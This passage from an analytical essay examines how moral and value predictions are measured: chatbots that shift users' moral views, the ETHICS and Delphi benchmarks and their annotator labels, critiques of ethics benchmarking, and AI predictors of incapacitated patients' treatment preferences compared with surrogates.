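In the first experiment, with 124 people, each chatbot shifted its users towards its own principles. Right after the conversations, the group with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based inclination than the other group, and the group with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher on utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group who answered without a chatbot. Compared with that group, users of the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rule-based inclination, and users of the utilitarian one scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian inclination.

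The researchers take the two-week result to mean that people had internalised the arguments. But the follow-up used the same dilemmas people had discussed with the chatbot, so some may have just remembered their conclusions. New dilemmas would have been a better test.

Lyu and colleagues also asked participants in the second experiment about eleven proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation and restrictions on gun ownership. They estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening people's rule-based inclination, made them less willing to vote for each of the eleven, although it was not set up to discuss the policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind. This evidence is weaker than the results on the dilemmas because the researchers could assign chatbots at random but not moral inclinations. Their estimate therefore assumes that nothing else explains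 the link between people's inclinations and their views on policy.

These chatbots argued for one moral theory through twenty dilemmas, which is more one-sided than most conversations with an AI assistant. But a system trained on predicted future values would also tend to favour particular answers, and it might talk to the same people for years. An evaluator would need a comparison group, like the one in the second experiment, to tell whether the system had predicted a change in people's values or caused it. It would be hard to keep that group away from the system, and from everyone who uses it, for the decades that a forecast might cover.

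## ETHICS, Delphi and the people who label moral benchmarks

ProgressGym took its ground truth from later centuries. Many moral benchmarks instead use the verdicts of a few living people (annotators) on short written scenarios. Researchers usually treat the answer that most annotators chose for a scenario (the majority label) as correct, and count how often a model matches it. ETHICS, a dataset from 2020, and Delphi, an AI system from 2021, are early examples. The models of that time are long out of date, but researchers still test new methods against the labels.

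### How the ETHICS labels came about

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tests how well language models can predict basic moral judgements, using a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts.

| Part | What people wrote | What a model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Reasons for treating someone differently from usual, and claims about what someone deserves | Whether the reason or claim is reasonable |
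| Deontology (the ethics of rules and duties) | Excuses for refusing a request, and supposed duties of a role such as teacher | Whether the excuse or duty is reasonable |
| Virtue ethics | Scenarios in which someone shows a character trait | Whether a given trait fits |
| Utilitarianism | Sets of scenarios ranked by how pleasant they are | Which of two is more pleasant |
| Commonsense morality | Things a narrator did, some clearly wrong and some not | Whether the narrator clearly did wrong |

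The team built it in four steps.

1. In spring 2020, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote most of the scenarios. They were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain who had passed a qualification test. For commonsense morality, the team avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.
2. Other workers labelled the scenarios again. For justice, deontology and commonsense morality, five people labelled each example, and the team kept it if at least four agreed. Character traits needed three votes out of three. Seven people checked each pleasantness ranking, and a majority had to agree with every comparison in it.
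3. The team took longer commonsense scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. It kept posts with at least 100 votes, at least 95 per cent of them for the same verdict, and dropped highly sexual or political ones.
4. Two small language models attempted the examples, and the ones they found hardest went into a separate "Hard Test" set.

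In one of the long scenarios, an unemployed engineering graduate kisses his wife goodbye every morning, tells everyone he has a job and spends the day in a public library. The label is "clearly in the wrong". In another, the narrator's girlfriend wants to leave town, and the narrator accepts a promotion that means staying for at least ten years without asking her first. Reddit users split on that one, so it went into a separate set of about 1,000 contested scenarios without a right answer.

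To count the Reddit votes, the team added up the upvotes on every comment that gave a clear verdict, so one reader could count several times, unlike in a typical poll. The team also told workers writing claims about what people deserve that "most people should agree" with their choice of reasonable and unreasonable examples, so a worker who followed the instructions was already forecasting other people's judgements.

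### What the agreement rule lets through

Four votes out of five sounds strict, but five people are a small sample. If a share p of the wider population would call an action wrong, and the five workers are independent draws from that population, the chance that at least four agree is:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁵ + 5(1 − p)⁴p

| Split in the population | Chance that the item passes | Share of passing items with the minority's answer |
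|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 92% | less than 0.1% |
| 70 to 30 | 56% | 6% |
| 60 to 40 | 42% | 21% |
| 50 to 50 | 38% | (no minority) |

This assumes that the four only had to agree with each other. Fewer items would pass if they also had to agree with the writer. Even so, the rule removes only some contested items, and avoiding divisive topics may have kept out more.

As a check, ten workers in India relabelled each short commonsense scenario in the test set. Their majority label matched the existing one 93.9 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues say in their discussion that this suggests some disagreement between cultures, but in an appendix they suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. The figure covers only uncontroversial scenarios on which the first group of workers had already agreed, so it is little evidence of how often Indians and Americans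 would agree on capital punishment.

The best model in 2020 averaged 71 per cent on the ordinary test and 48 per cent on the hard one. On commonsense morality alone, the top score on the ordinary test was already 90 per cent.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, went further and built a system to judge any everyday situation a user typed in. The team, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, combined 1.7 million judgements from five existing datasets, including ETHICS, into the Commonsense Norm Bank. They used templates to turn the judgements into questions and answers, then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on them.

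Delphi handled small changes of context well. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On Norm Bank examples not seen in training, it gave the "correct" judgement 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-3, without that training, scored 60.2 per cent.

The public demo received over four million queries and gave some embarrassing answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, and rated it unacceptable only at $15 billion. Visitors also got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

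The team revised the preprint in 2022, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published a version under a more modest title, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

### Two ways to read a label

The label "wrong" on a scenario can be read descriptively, to mean that most annotators said the action was wrong, or morally, to mean that the action is wrong. Anyone can check the descriptive reading by counting votes, but a count alone can't establish the moral one. The ETHICS and Delphi teams each make both kinds of claim.

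| Claim | Source | Reading it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Models can predict widespread moral judgements | Hendrycks and colleagues | Descriptive |
| Predicting commonsense labels tests knowledge of what *should be*, and not only of what is | Hendrycks and colleagues | Moral |
| Delphi predicts people's ethical judgements | Jiang and colleagues | Descriptive |
| GPT-3's 60.2 per cent shows a "lack of moral sense" | Jiang and colleagues | Moral |
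| Language models without moral training show "unjust biases" | Jiang and colleagues | Moral |

The claim about GPT-3 shows the difference, because a low score is evidence of poor moral judgement only if the annotators judged well. An abolitionist in 1700 would have disagreed about slavery with most annotators drawn from that period, and few people today would attribute the disagreement to the abolitionist's poor moral judgement.

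Delphi's creators also relied on the moral reading when they discussed its mistakes. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes them as saying that being in a hurry "should never be an acceptable condition" for running a red light. They are surely right, but on the descriptive reading, "acceptable" would have been the correct answer if most annotators had excused the hurried driver.

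The moral reading is easiest to defend for items on which nearly everyone agrees. Hardly anybody thinks it is fine to kick a dog for no reason, and most people would grant that such agreement is some evidence of being right. ETHICS removed contested items, which made its labels more plausible as moral truths but made the test less informative about the questions on which people most want guidance.

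### One model, four scores

Suppose a large panel of annotators splits 70 to 30 on each of a benchmark's 100 items, and a model always predicts the majority's answer.

| What its answers are compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| The panel's majority labels | 100% |
| The answer of one panel member, drawn at random for each item | 70% |
| The majority among three panel members, drawn at random for each item | 78% |
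| The majority labels of a second panel, which differ on 20 items | 80% |

The model gives the same 100 answers every time. No model that gives a single answer per item can expect to score above 70 per cent against randomly drawn members, so 70 per cent is a perfect result here. The 78 per cent is the chance that at least two of the three people drawn hold the majority view (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). On the other 22 per cent of items, the minority's view would become the "right" answer by chance alone.

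According to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), Delphi's developers used panels of three, as in the example. They asked each panel of crowdworkers whether one of Delphi's free-text judgements was plausible, and took the majority answer. Asking whether a judgement is plausible is more lenient than asking workers for their own verdicts. Someone who sees nothing wrong with ignoring a friend's phone call may still find "it's rude" plausible, so either answer might pass on a contested item.

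None of the four scores is the model's score on the moral reading. If the majority were wrong about ten of the items, that score would be 90 per cent, but no amount of extra labelling would show which ten.

### The argument over Delphi

Talat and colleagues think the whole project rests on a confusion. They have three main objections.

- **The labels mix different kinds of judgement.** Delphi said "it's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" about drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first is health advice and the second a religious rule. Someone had to decide that both belonged in a test of morality.
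- **The annotators were not a cross-section of anybody.** Three of the five source datasets draw heavily on the Reddit forum that the ETHICS team also used, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. Where the source datasets describe their annotators, these were mostly white and North American. Delphi's developers called their data diverse but at first gave no demographic figures for their own workers. (The revised preprint has an appendix on this.)
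- **A prediction turns into a prescription.** The developers called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, but a system that answers "it's wrong" is telling people what they ought to do.

The third objection is the most important, but it is slightly overstated. Talat and colleagues say that a model that generates moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. But the same model could have answered "most of our American crowdworkers would call this rude", which is a forecast about crowdworkers. Williams's outsider is in the same position, since he can confirm what the pupils say about Weeds without using the name himself. Delphi's answers were instead phrased the way a pupil would phrase them. That phrasing, and the choice to name the model after an oracle, invited users to mistake a prediction for a verdict.

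Talat and colleagues also attack averaging. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a contest to judge the weight of an ox came very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues object that there are no scales for checking a crowd's moral judgments, and that majorities in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. Even if there is a true moral answer, as a moral realist could insist, a crowd's average could miss it. Averaging works on the ox because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancel. A shared prejudice pushes most of the guesses in the same direction, and adding more people doesn't correct that.

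Jiang and colleagues answer with a theory from the philosopher John Rawls. On their account, Rawls wanted ethics to combine a bottom-up method, which builds principles from many people's moral opinions, with a top-down one, which rejects popular beliefs that conflict with justice. They present Delphi as a first step towards the bottom-up part. They add that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants, and that regulation and human supervision can't catch everything, so they think a flawed moral sense is better than none. The 2022 revision also lists a philosopher, Regina Rini, as an author, which partly answers the complaint that nearly everyone involved was a computer scientist.

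The appeal to Rawls is a fair defence of the research, but anyone who makes it has to accept most of what the critics said about the product. Without the top-down half, Delphi had no way to reject a popular prejudice, yet the demo presented its verdicts as if the process were complete. The argument from necessity also needs more than the descriptive reading, because it assumes that the annotators' opinions are good enough to act on. That may well be true for questions about bears and phone calls, but it is much less clear for hiring.

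### Is a benchmark for ethics impossible?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) make a more general argument in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*. They start from a definition of a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric for measuring performance on a task.

1. A benchmark for ethics needs a ground truth, which here means moral facts that researchers can find out.
2. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral facts. If there are none, the benchmark has nothing to measure against.
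3. What researchers actually collect is opinion. Treating it as the morally correct answer derives an "ought" from an "is".
4. Even if there are moral facts, the world contains endlessly many rare situations, and no dataset can cover them all.
5. So a benchmark for ethics is impossible either way.

Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that let millions of people say whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They argue that if a car matches the average player's answers, this shows only that it agrees with the players. They also object to using moral dilemmas as test items, because philosophers design dilemmas to have no agreed answer. This second objection doesn't apply to ETHICS, which excludes dilemmas by design.

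The third step is sound, and it restates the gap between the two readings. The fourth is weaker than it looks. Rare situations are a problem for every benchmark, including those for reading X-rays or recognising pedestrians. They show that a good score can't guarantee good behaviour everywhere, but a benchmark can still measure something, as a driving test does without covering every road. Without the fourth step, the argument shows only that nobody knows whether a benchmark for ethics is possible, because nobody has settled whether there are moral facts. The second step also infers "no ground truth" from "no moral realism" too quickly, since relativists and some constructivists reject realism but still think moral claims can be true.

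LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers talk about "values" instead of "ethics", because then they have to say which values and whose. They suggest claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C."

An obvious reply to their impossibility claim is that predicting a named group's judgements is a well-defined task. An example is the claim that, in spring 2020, a particular model gave the same verdict as most of a panel of American crowdworkers on 90 per cent of short everyday scenarios. An error theorist and a moral realist can check this claim together. Rare situations are also less of a problem for this task, because researchers can put a strange new case to the panel.

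The reply works, but it doesn't refute them, because their own formula asks for much the same thing. It answers the charge of impossibility only for a benchmark that gives up the word "ethics". It also doesn't rescue ETHICS and Delphi as they stand. "People who happened to be on Mechanical Turk" is only loosely a group, since nobody can draw a fresh sample from it and expect the same mix. Picking the group is also a value judgement. A benchmark based on the majority view in a town that despises its Roma residents could be perfectly well defined, and the residents would still have good reason to object to any system that used it.

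LaCroix and Luccioni's switch to "values" has a small problem. They call values "unambiguously relative", but a few pages earlier they describe the belief in objective values as the commonsense view. A realist would say that some things are worth valuing no matter who values them. If "values" just means what some group in fact values, their proposal is clearer and is good advice.

### Labels without labellers

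The labels were still in use in 2026, after the models they were made for had fallen out of use. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, published in January, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) use both the Norm Bank and ETHICS to test whether a language model already has moral judgement after its initial training on text, before any training on labelled examples.

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, lets a model label the data itself. It starts with a few examples that carry random labels, then keeps proposing new labels and changes to old ones. A set of labels y₁ to yₙ for examples x₁ to xₙ gets a score along these lines:

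score = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − penalty for contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. The penalty applies to labels that can't all be true, such as "A is better than B" together with "B is better than A". The algorithm keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck.

The researchers tried this on four open models from 2024. On a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank items, each model's own labels matched the human ones at least 81 per cent of the time. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, the smallest Llama model went from 65 to 86 per cent and Mistral from 67 to 96. Both reached only 60 per cent on utilitarian comparisons. Further training on the models' own labels worked about as well as training on human labels, and slightly better on the Norm Bank for three of the four models.

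So no human labels went into the method, but human labels decided whether it had succeeded. On the descriptive reading this is fine, and the result is interesting. Text written by people contains enough about their moral opinions for a model to predict what annotators will say without seeing a single label. (Both datasets had been public for years when developers trained these models, so some of the labels may have been in the training text.)

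On the moral reading, the result is much harder to interpret. Alizadeh and colleagues want to avoid human labels partly because such labels carry social biases. But if the algorithm had found labels that were less biased than the annotators', each improvement would have counted as an error. Coherence alone can't show that the labels are right either. As the researchers acknowledge, earlier methods based only on consistency often failed because some irrelevant feature of the text fitted the constraints just as well. Somebody has to check that the model has sorted the examples by right and wrong rather than, say, by politeness, and here they use the annotators' labels to do it.

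The 96 per cent also suggests that the commonsense test can measure little further progress. The Indian panel agreed with the same kind of label 93.9 per cent of the time, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the samples differ. Once a model matches the original labels about as often as a second group of humans does, any further gain may just mean that it has learned the original labellers' habits.

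One of their tests, created by Delphi's developers, doesn't depend on annotators. It combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 sentences. A model fails when it denies a right to some group. Chat models failed on 9.9 per cent of the sentences and the self-labelling method on 4.1 per cent. The evaluators have openly chosen a moral standard that most readers will share, but the wording causes a problem. Half of the test uses statements about the world as it is, such as that a given group has the right to leave any country, and the groups include people from North Korea. A model that answers "false" may be factually correct rather than prejudiced. Failures were much rarer when the statements used "should have". The researchers' explanation is that models have learned people's aspirations against bias, but the result fits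 the factual explanation at least as well.

### Keeping the disagreement

Much of this trouble starts when researchers reduce a split vote to a single label. They could record the split instead, as *ChronoCulture* does with survey answers. Suppose that, for each of the 100 items in the worked example, one model predicts that everybody will side with the majority and another predicts a split of 70 to 30. Both score 100 per cent against majority labels. Against the actual shares, the first is off by 30 points on every item and the second is exactly right.

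The ETHICS team took a small step in this direction with 1,000 contested scenarios, on which the Reddit vote lay between 40 and 60 per cent. The team tested whether models were less certain about these than about clear-cut ones. It measured how often a model was less sure of a randomly chosen contested scenario than of a randomly chosen clear one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The three models scored 56, 58 and 69 per cent. A model that can't tell when people disagree will sound as confident about contested scenarios as about clear ones. The team could have published Reddit's vote share for every long scenario, but according to the dataset's documentation, it didn't save the raw data.

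Measuring the share of people who choose each answer takes more annotators than finding the majority label. If the true share is p and n people answer, the standard error of the measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n). If people split 70 to 30 on an item, the standard error is about 20 points with five annotators, and reducing it to 5 points takes 84. With 84 annotators per item, a dataset the size of ETHICS would need about 11 million judgements. A thousand well-chosen items would need 84,000, which is affordable. For most purposes, a small dataset with reliable shares would be more useful than a huge one with a handful of votes per item.

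A share also depends on who is in the panel. Suppose two-thirds of the annotators come from a group in which 90 per cent call an action wrong, and one-third from a group in which 30 per cent do. The overall share is 70 per cent. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 50 per cent, even with everyone's views unchanged. Reporting the groups separately keeps the mix from affecting the result and shows that most of the smaller group disagrees with the overall majority. Pi and colleagues identified their groups separately but scored each by its majority answer, which hides the minority within each group.

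Recording what share of each named group gives each answer makes the labels accurate as descriptions, but it doesn't determine what a system should do. If a user asks an assistant whether to report a colleague, "58 per cent of Americans would" may not be much help. A developer could instruct the assistant to side with the majority every time. That would bring back the majority label, but at least the developer would have chosen it openly, and the people affected would know whom to argue with.

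## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would have wanted

Knowing how a group's opinions divide is of limited help to a doctor treating one unconscious person. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. Medical staff revive her, but her brain has gone without oxygen for too long. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted doctors to stop the feeding and let her die. S never wrote an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would accept if she could no longer decide.

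When a patient cannot decide, most American states tell doctors to turn to a relative or another surrogate. The surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a counterfactual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (doctors ought to act on the answer). Only the answer to the question is a value forecast. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* estimates that a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when an important decision comes up, so hospitals need many such forecasts.

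### How often relatives are right

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their systematic review from the year before, which covered 16 studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 151 scenarios, nearly all about life-sustaining treatment. In a typical scenario, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma that is unlikely to end, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops. Patients answered for themselves while still competent. The researchers then asked each surrogate separately to predict the patient's answer.

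Surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports from the same review that accuracy was 79 per cent for scenarios about the patient's current health, but 58 per cent for scenarios about dementia, where families often need the forecast most. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make surrogates more accurate. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29 per cent more accurate.

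A score of 68 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how accurate a simple rule would have been. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered four imaginary strokes, and the surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 76.5 per cent of the time on average. One scenario offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96 per cent of the answers correctly, but 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for every patient would have been more accurate.

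The researchers corrected for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if surrogates' answers were unrelated to their own patients' answers. Patients and surrogates each chose the drug 97.5 per cent of the time, so p_e is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, and κ is only 0.18 out of a possible 1. For a scenario about joining one kind of clinical trial, κ was −0.02, which is no better than chance.

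Which measure to use depends on what the score is for. Patients mostly care about getting the treatment they want, and raw agreement measures that. Someone who wants to justify asking the husband, rather than applying the same rule to every patient, needs kappa or a comparison with the rule.

### Predicting from other people's answers

Shalowitz and colleagues tried such a rule. They used American polls to predict that patients would want life-saving treatment if the treatment offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent.

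The surrogates did about ten points better here than in the full review, probably because the comparison used easier scenarios. The researchers had to leave out health states that the polls didn't cover, which probably helped the rule as well. Many scenarios gave no odds of recovery, only phrases such as "unlikely", so someone had to decide which descriptions counted as hopeful.

Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into the patient preference predictor, which would use large surveys to learn how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age and sex, then predict what a particular patient would choose. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues built what they call the first proof of concept that uses machine learning. Using data on 1,811 people from the Swiss part of a European survey of older adults, they tried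 to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the people and tested them on the rest.

All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6 per cent. In the 2019/2020 round of the same survey, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues found that 65.2 per cent of 1,469 people aged 58 and over wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among Starke's participants, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been about 65 per cent accurate. The best model would then have beaten that by only five or six percentage points, and the partners by even less.

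In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed their personalised predictor, a language model that would be trained on a patient's own emails, blog posts, health records or interviews to answer questions roughly as the patient would. Nobody had finished and formally tested this version by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version in development in Singapore that would learn a person's priorities by taking them through medical scenarios.

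The closest tests with large language models are less encouraging, though they weren't about medical treatment. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared models' answers with those of the people they were imitating. Accuracy was 74.8 per cent with rich personal data and 73.4 per cent with none, while random answers scored 62.9 per cent. Rich data did not significantly improve accuracy over demographics alone, although it did improve the correlation between the models' answers and the people's. Interviews about illness and death might add more, but this hasn't been tested.

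Some tests use a lower baseline for human accuracy. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that GPT-4 beat caregivers, but puts caregivers' typical accuracy at 50 per cent, compared with 68 per cent in the 2006 review.

### The choice nobody can observe

All the medical tests described so far compare predictions with what people say about an imagined illness. Substituted judgement requires predicting what the patient would choose in the real one. Earp and colleagues explain that nobody can check this directly, because there may be no record of what the patient wanted and the patient can't answer now. If doctors stop treatment, the patient may die without being able to say whether this was right. Patients who recover can be asked, but the illness may have changed their views.

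The defenders propose comparing methods on the same hypothetical cases and, where possible, studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers could make a prediction from older data, ask the patient shortly before capacity is lost, and ask again if the patient recovers. This sensible plan would narrow the gap between the patient's answer and the real decision, but would not close it.

Hypothetical answers may also rest on mistakes. In the Swiss survey, only 9.3 per cent of respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving to hospital discharge after resuscitation outside hospital. People who overestimated the chance were more likely to want resuscitation. Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation* describes another survey in which 80 per cent wanted it, and quotes the researcher Sabina Hunziker as saying that many would probably decide against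 it if they knew the odds. A predictor that correctly forecast an uninformed answer would be scored as accurate even if that answer rested on a mistake.

The orders in medical records can differ from patients' stated preferences. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the two agreed only 30.2 per cent of the time. A predictor trained on those orders could learn what doctors wrote down rather than what patients wanted.

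One critic, Schwan, asks whether a predictor should aim at the choice the patient would actually make or at the choice that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues prefer the patient's values. If someone has always refused injections out of a morbid fear of needles, they say, doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous medicine once that person is unconscious. This is plausible, but it shifts the target towards idealised values, while the tests still score predictions against the choices people report. If the patient had answered "no needles" in a survey, a predictor that looked past the phobia would be marked wrong. To mark it right, an evaluator would have to decide which of the patient's refusals express deep values and which are only fears. Patients with religious objections, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood, would have good reason to want to know who makes that decision.

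### When patients change their minds

Treatment preferences also change. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked the same patients more than once. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, the review found that preferences were stable for most patients but changed unpredictably for about 30 per cent. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients and found less stability. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

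Part of the difference comes from how Murali and colleagues counted. A patient was unstable if any answer changed at any point, so asking more often gives more chances to find a change. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance of a different answer each time researchers repeat a question. With two interviews, 15 per cent of patients would count as unstable. With seven, the most in any of these studies, 62 per cent would (1 − 0.85⁶). That figure is the chance of at least one change across all seven interviews, not the chance that an answer from last month is out of date. The review did find more instability in studies with more interviews.

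Some of the changes follow a pattern. In individual studies, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment, and those who felt hopeless were more likely to move towards comfort and quality of life. Some wishes are also steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Ratings of the importance of being comfortable stayed the same for 86 per cent of them, but ratings of the importance of extending life stayed the same for only 61 per cent. Most scenarios in the surrogate studies concern extending life, the less stable of the two preferences.

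Unstable answers limit the score that even a perfect predictor could get. Suppose that everyone has a steady preference on a yes-or-no question, but gives an answer that matches it only with probability q, independently each time. The share who give the same answer twice (the retest rate, r) is then:

r = q² + (1 − q)²

A predictor that knew everybody's steady preference would score q. Solving for q gives:

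q = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

The last column of the table assumes that a surrogate's mistakes have nothing to do with the patient's slips.

| Retest rate | Best possible score | True accuracy of a surrogate who scores 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 70% |
| 80% | 89% | 73% |
| 70% | 82% | 78% |

Relatives may therefore know patients somewhat better than the 68 per cent suggests. The same correction would also raise the predictors' scores, so it doesn't improve how relatives compare with them.

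Researchers often report accuracy as a share of the retest rate, which is how often people repeat their own earlier answers. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), language models imitating real people got 71.72 per cent of answers right. That was 87.67 per cent of the retest rate, which implies a retest rate of about 82 per cent. This relative score is easy to confuse with plain accuracy. Earp and colleagues describe a study in which models built from interviews with 1,052 people achieved about 85 per cent of those people's own consistency over two weeks. Elsewhere they call this an accuracy of about 85 per cent, and say that a medical predictor that reached it would be much better than most surrogates. But if people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, 85 per cent of that would be an accuracy of 68 per cent, the same as the surrogates' score.

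The calculation counts every changed answer as a mistake. If patients really change their minds, a predictor with recent information could do better than one with perfect information about last year's preference. A retest rate alone can't distinguish mistakes from real changes of mind, but asking patients why their answers changed might, at least when they know the reason.

### Earlier wishes against present ones

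Sometimes the patient still has wishes, but they conflict with earlier ones. A woman might write at 65 that she would want no antibiotics if she developed severe dementia, and at 78 have both severe dementia and pneumonia. She doesn't remember the document, she enjoys the weekly singing, and she holds out her arm for the nurse. It is easy to forecast correctly what she would have said at 65, but that may be the wrong forecast to act on.

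Earp and colleagues aim to predict the preferences a patient held when she could last make decisions for herself. They add that doctors should ask about her present attitudes, which may be clues to the earlier ones or may deserve consideration in their own right. Neither a survey nor a better model can determine how much weight the woman's attitudes at 78 should get relative to her attitudes at 65. An evaluator who scores predictions only against the document gives her attitudes at 78 no weight.

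People treat dementia differently, even when the patient's earlier wish is clear. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) describes a survey in which 5,965 people read about seriously ill older patients and said what a surrogate should choose. When patients had requested life-sustaining treatment in an advance directive, participants recommended it for 66.3 per cent of those without dementia and 41.0 per cent of those with dementia. Some participants may have thought that dementia made the directive less binding, and others that life with dementia was less worth prolonging. Recommendations against treatment for either reason look like bad predictions when scored against the directive, although the participants may not have been trying to predict anything.

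### Accuracy and authority

We can sort objections to these predictors by whether they would still apply to a predictor that was never wrong. Those that would are about authority, meaning who should decide the patient's treatment, and the rest are about accuracy.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, raised a concern about accuracy: a personalised language model could fall back on the most common view in its general training data, even for a patient who held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can control how strongly a model relies on personal data, and that tests will show whether it works. But average accuracy wouldn't be a sufficient test. In one American survey, 75 per cent of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A predictor that always predicted "no" would do well on average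 but be wrong about everyone who wanted to be kept alive.

Social media posts may also misrepresent a patient's values, because people often show only the version of themselves they want others to see. Defenders of predictors reply that patients also try to make a good impression when they discuss their wishes with doctors, and that a predictor could use interviews instead. Other critics want certainty that the prediction matches the patient's preferences, but no relative could offer that either, so it would be odd to demand it only of the software.

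A separate objection is that a forecast can be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose a predictor correctly forecasts that S would have refused feeding, on the basis that most women of her age and education would. Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal argue that acting on the forecast still fails to respect her, because nothing in it depends on what she valued. Greater accuracy wouldn't answer this objection, which is about whether such a forecast has the authority to guide her care.

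Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly to meet this objection. They also deny that doctors must understand a preference to respect it. If a patient would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, it helps to know that, even if nobody knows why. A language model could also offer reasons. Their example is a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke.

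The reply about Grandpa seems right insofar as the aim is to give him what he wanted. The email is a less convincing defence of the predictor, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on its prediction. The family would have to check the email and judge it for themselves. They would then be relying on John's own words, and a search of his inbox might have been enough.

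Critics also fear that the patient's own voice will get lost. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites an ethics committee's warning that digital traces and recorded conversations don't automatically count as an expressed wish. John may have written something to comfort a friend, without expecting a doctor to read it decades later. Defenders answer that people should choose in advance which data a predictor may use. This gives patients some authority over the method, though consenting to a prediction is not the same as making the decision.

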